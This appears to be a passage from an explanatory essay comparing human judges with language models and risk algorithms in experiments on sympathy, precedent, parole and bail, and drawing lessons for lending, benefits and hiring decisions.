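Researchers who study judges can do something close to rerunning Mark's appeal with a different father. They write a case, change one detail about a litigant and give the versions to different judges at random. If the detail has no legal relevance and the decisions still differ, sympathy is the likely reason. Researchers can also vary the law to see how closely judges follow it. These experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers see every decision and don't need to know what happened to the litigant afterwards.

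*Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) tested whether real judges' feelings about litigants affect their decisions. In one experiment, judges were more likely to release people from a credit card debt if they had borrowed to care for a sick relative than if they had borrowed for a spring break trip. The researchers concluded that judges do not seem able to put such feelings aside.

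Most American judges say that they can and should decide cases on the law alone. Elena Kagan told senators before she joined the Supreme Court that "it's law all the way down". William Brennan, an earlier justice, was a rare exception. He credited his opinion in *Goldberg v. Kelly* partly to empathy for people who might wrongly lose their welfare benefits. That 1970 decision gave people a right to a hearing before a state stopped their welfare payments, including claimants whom no judge would have liked.

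Sympathy is sometimes part of a judge's job. Wistrich and his co-authors note in a summary on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that judges must consider a defendant's background when sentencing. The experiments below mostly concern decisions where sympathy has no legal role.

### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal, with minor changes. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one. Separately, the researchers varied whether a precedent, an earlier decision on the same point of law, supported the lower court's ruling. This two-by-two design produces four versions of the case. The invented figures below show how two very different deciders would respond to them:

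| Precedent | Defendant | Ruling upheld by someone who follows only the law | Ruling upheld by someone moved only by sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the ruling | Unsympathetic | 80% | 75% |
| Supports the ruling | Sympathetic | 80% | 35% |
| Contradicts the ruling | Unsympathetic | 30% | 75% |
| Contradicts the ruling | Sympathetic | 30% | 35% |

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and questions of policy, and never mentioned what the defendant was like.

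Only 31 judges took part, so a few different votes would have changed the result considerably, and the precedent was weak. The finding about precedent has since held up in a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, described in *Judges in the Lab*, in which precedent had a barely detectable effect.

Law students did the opposite. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the war crimes case to 91 students at elite American law schools. The students followed the precedent and paid little attention to the defendant's character.

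In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago then gave the case to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Posner and Saran call it a formalist judge, meaning one who applies legal rules without considering anything else.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. According to Tech.co's *Study*, they explained legal realism, the theory that judges respond to social and emotional considerations as well as rules, and prompted the model to consider justice beyond the law. They even told it to take sympathy into account. None of this worked. Their paper, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss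 them as legally irrelevant.

### A car accident and a limit on damages

Posner and Saran repeated the comparison in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), using GPT-5 and a more ordinary case. A court in Wyoming or South Dakota is hearing a claim over a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. The choice matters because one state's law limits the damages the injured person can recover.

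The human results came from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), which gave the case to 61 federal judges. Some judges had to follow a fairly strict rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to apply a looser standard and choose the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers also varied which state's law these tests pointed to and which party was more sympathetic.

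In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. In an earlier version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a limit. In the 2023 version, they describe this as some bias in favor of the person suing, under both the rule and the standard.

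GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct result every time. Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge applying a loose standard may be using the discretion it allows. The experiment also covers one narrow question that written law answers, unlike many of the questions federal judges decide.

Together, the two experiments are good evidence that these models follow written law more closely than judges do. The experiments' results are much less consistent on why judges depart from it. Sympathy for a person seemed to explain the departures in the war crimes case but not in the accident case.

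### Did the judges err or soften a bad result?

Posner and Saran are inclined to see the judges' departures from the law as a strength. On this reading, an experienced judge knows when a strict application of the rules would be unjust. Their main clue is that GPT-4o decided like a student. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

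The clue is weaker than it sounds, because students may follow precedent because their professors have just trained them to, and experience can give a judge bad habits as well as wisdom. Most of us would prefer an experienced judge to a student for many reasons, such as the ability to run a trial, but that doesn't mean every difference between them favors the judge.

The war crimes result could also mean that the judges went easier on a defendant they liked, since the defendants differed only in ways that had no legal bearing on the appeal. We can't tell whether the judges were lenient. In the invented table, the judge moved by sympathy upholds the ruling 35 percent of the time for the sympathetic defendant and 75 percent for the unsympathetic one. The sympathetic defendant received mercy if 75 percent is the right rate, but if it is 35 percent, the judge's dislike led to harsher treatment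 of the unsympathetic one.

Whichever it was, the judges did not write it down, and a defendant can't appeal against a dislike that the judgment doesn't mention. Posner objects that an AI system's stated reasons may not be what drives its decisions, but the best-known experiment in his own field suggests the same is true of judges.

The accident case offers better evidence for the kinder reading. Judges who awarded full compensation regardless of which party was sympathetic may have thought the limit on damages was unfair. But suppose an injured driver has lost $400,000 and the law limits damages to $250,000. A judge who ignores the limit makes the defendant or an insurer pay the driver another $150,000, which legislators had decided against. Jeffrie Murphy, whose dilemma treats mercy as either unjust or redundant, would probably call this an injustice to the defendant.

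Neither experiment tested whether judges depart from the rule more often when it does more harm, as a wise judge should. To separate wisdom from error, researchers would have to vary how unjust the law's result is rather than how likeable the litigant is.

### What models do by default, and what they can be told to do

The language model Claude drafted a summary of *Judge AI* for a Columbia Law School blog, and Posner and Saran edited it lightly. The summary states that GPT-4o's formalism is deeply embedded in its architecture. That claim goes further than their experiment supports. The experiment shows only what one model did by default, and that several instructions failed to change it in one kind of case.

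The case may also have been a poor test of mercy. When an appeal depends on a point of law, the decider is right to ignore the defendant's charm. A hardship clause makes a person's circumstances part of the law, so even a strict formalist would have to consider them. An attractive defendant did not change GPT-4o's decision, but that is little evidence of whether it would apply the hardship clause that the Dutch government refused to write in 2004.

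In other studies, irrelevant facts do sway language models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for a human bias in favour of victims. In one story, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The damage has no bearing on the student's character, but people rate her about half a point higher on a nine-point scale of moral character when the classmate breaks the iPad. The models' ratings rose by between 0.5 and 1.9 points. This is a small study by a high school student, with ten valid answers for most questions. It also measures opinions of victims rather than leniency towards wrongdoers, and more sympathy for a victim could well mean a harsher sentence for the accused.

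Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, found that GPT-4o's judgements of guilt changed when they changed the order of the same incriminating and exonerating facts. The effect was weaker in the newer GPT-5.2, and careful prompting did not reliably remove it from either model.

A hearing would be pointless if argument could never change a model's decision, but a model that was too easily persuaded would favor whoever had the best lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to measure how much a model's decisions depend on the quality of the advocates. Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which real judges had disagreed, and had stronger and weaker AI advocates argue each side before a model acting as judge. If a model sided with a tenant 70 percent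 of the time when she had the better advocate and 40 percent when she had the worse one, her chance of winning would differ by 30 percentage points depending on her advocate. Earlier research cited in the paper found that larger models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were harder to persuade. That would protect people who can't afford a good lawyer, but it might also make it harder for someone with an unusual case to be heard.

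A defendant's own words often make no difference, and when they do, they can backfire. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. The simulated jurors decided each case with and without a statement in which the defendant expressed remorse, asked for sympathy or tried to justify the act. In 15 of the 20 models, the statement made the average verdict more severe. The results for four of them show the range:

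| Model | Statement made the verdict milder | No change | Statement made the verdict more severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| Qwen3 | 11% | 70% | 19% |

Human jurors can react the same way, because an emotional appeal may sound like an admission of guilt. Still, the choice of model would matter a great deal to a defendant. A plea for mercy was about three times as likely to help as to hurt when Gemini 3 Flash decided the case, but more likely to hurt than help when Claude Opus 4.6 did.

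Wu gave each simulated juror a background and political views, and the jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants with backgrounds like their own. So written instructions can change how lenient a model is, although Wu's reproduced a human failing and Posner and Saran's had no effect on GPT-4o. An agency that wanted a model to consider hardship could not assume that telling it to would work. It would have to test the instruction on hundreds of files in which only the hardship varied. An official could not be tested this way, because they would remember having seen the same file before.

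### Prisoners who came before lunch

Who benefits from a judge's mercy seems to depend on the time of day, according to a study of Israeli parole boards. For *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined more than 1,000 rulings. Liu recounts that the chance of a favorable ruling was about 65 percent just after a food break and fell to nearly zero before the next one. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, which is to keep the prisoner in prison.

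But the boards did not hear cases in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out in a reply the same year that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. In their data, those prisoners succeeded about 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and his co-authors answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether a prisoner had a lawyer.

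The difference between 35 and 15 percent is too small to explain a fall from 65 percent to almost nothing. But the psychologist Andreas Glöckner showed in 2016 that scheduling could explain more of the fall. Favorable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will mostly hear short ones then, and most of those will be refusals. His simulations suggest that the original study overestimated the effect of hunger or fatigue, though they do not rule out such an effect.

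The study is therefore poor evidence that a judge's lunch determines who goes free. The gap between prisoners with and without lawyers may be more important. Part of that gap is probably because prisoners with better cases are more likely to find a lawyer, but some prisoners may have stayed in prison because nobody presented their case well.

### Bail and the judges who override a score

Bail decisions are a harder test of human leniency, because they rest largely on a prediction that can be checked later. A judge decides whether someone waiting for trial can go home, and a main concern is whether the person will return to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors, uses records of several hundred thousand defendants in New York City to compare judges with a machine-learning model.

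The researchers got around the selection problem by comparing strict and lenient judges who had similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 15 of the 90 miss their court date. Stricter judges release 80 of a similar 100, and 12 miss theirs. The researchers can use the model to choose ten of the lenient judges' 90 to jail. If six of those ten had missed court, then nine of the remaining 80 did, compared with 12 of the strict judges' 80, so the model has done better while jailing the same number of people.

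By this kind of calculation, the model could have cut crime, which the study measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. Or the city could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. The second option would have been much more lenient, and it would not have depended on judges feeling pity. The judges had been releasing many of the riskiest defendants while jailing safer ones.

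These are simulations, and they count only the outcome the model was predicting. They leave out other reasons a judge may have had for releasing a risky defendant, such as that she was caring for two young children. The risk assessment tools that courts use have also had much smaller effects than the simulated ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the evidence in *Man and Machine* and find at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, partly because judges often override the tools. The tools aren't especially accurate either. Given one defendant who went on to fail and one who did not, a typical pretrial tool gives the first a higher risk score 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

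Judges who override a tool also have to recognize a real "broken leg", a useful fact that the tool lacks. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges must separate such facts, like genuine remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, like a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness.

A minority of judges can improve on an algorithm by overriding it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who overrode a risk score in bail cases. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

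Letting every judge override the score freely would, on average, make a court's predictions worse, but banning overrides would lose the best judges' knowledge. A court could instead track how each judge's overrides turn out and give more freedom to those who do well. But the study measures accuracy, so a merciful judge, like the merciful loan officer, could be among the 90 percent.

Overrides also favor some groups over others, and the freedom to make them allows both discrimination and mercy. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes research finding that when Kentucky introduced a risk tool to reform bail, judges ignored its recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar White ones. Racial disparities in release grew, while the total number of people released did not. Judges in Virginia were also harsher on Black defendants than on others with the same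 score. But they often departed from the tool when it would have lengthened young offenders' sentences by counting youth as a risk.

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania and found that they overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool meant to help identify people for alternatives to prison. The state had removed so much from the tool in response to criticism that judges saw only a small box containing either a suggestion to seek "Additional Information" or "NA".

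### From the courtroom to the loan office

The bail studies are probably most relevant to lending. A bail judge and a loan officer both predict what someone will do, and both face the selection problem. If most judges can't improve on a fairly crude score, we shouldn't expect most loan officers to. But a bank loses its own money on a bad loan, so its officers have one more reason than judges do to be careful, and perhaps to be less generous.

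The experiments on sympathy are closer to decisions about public benefits, in which an official applies legal rules to a person's circumstances. But the federal judges had at least 50 minutes for one case and written arguments from both sides. They have lifetime appointments, so nobody can dismiss them for an unpopular ruling. A benefits official may have a few minutes, an incomplete form and a manager with a savings target. The Dutch officials who felt sorry for parents had far less freedom to act on that sympathy than any of these judges.

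Hiring is even less like judging a court case. The law prohibits employers from discriminating against certain groups, but it doesn't determine which of 400 applicants deserves the job, so legal compliance can't distinguish a good decision from a bad one. An employer who hires one applicant out of mercy also has to turn another away.

Posner and Saran also tested a different kind of system from MiDAS, the Robodebt software or a credit score, because their models can read and discuss a case file. Neither GPT-5's perfect record on choice of law nor GPT-4o's lack of sympathy for a defendant is evidence for or against those older systems. Banks and agencies that adopt language models will need their own experiments, in which real loan officers and caseworkers decide the same files as the model and the applicant's hardship is the detail that changes.
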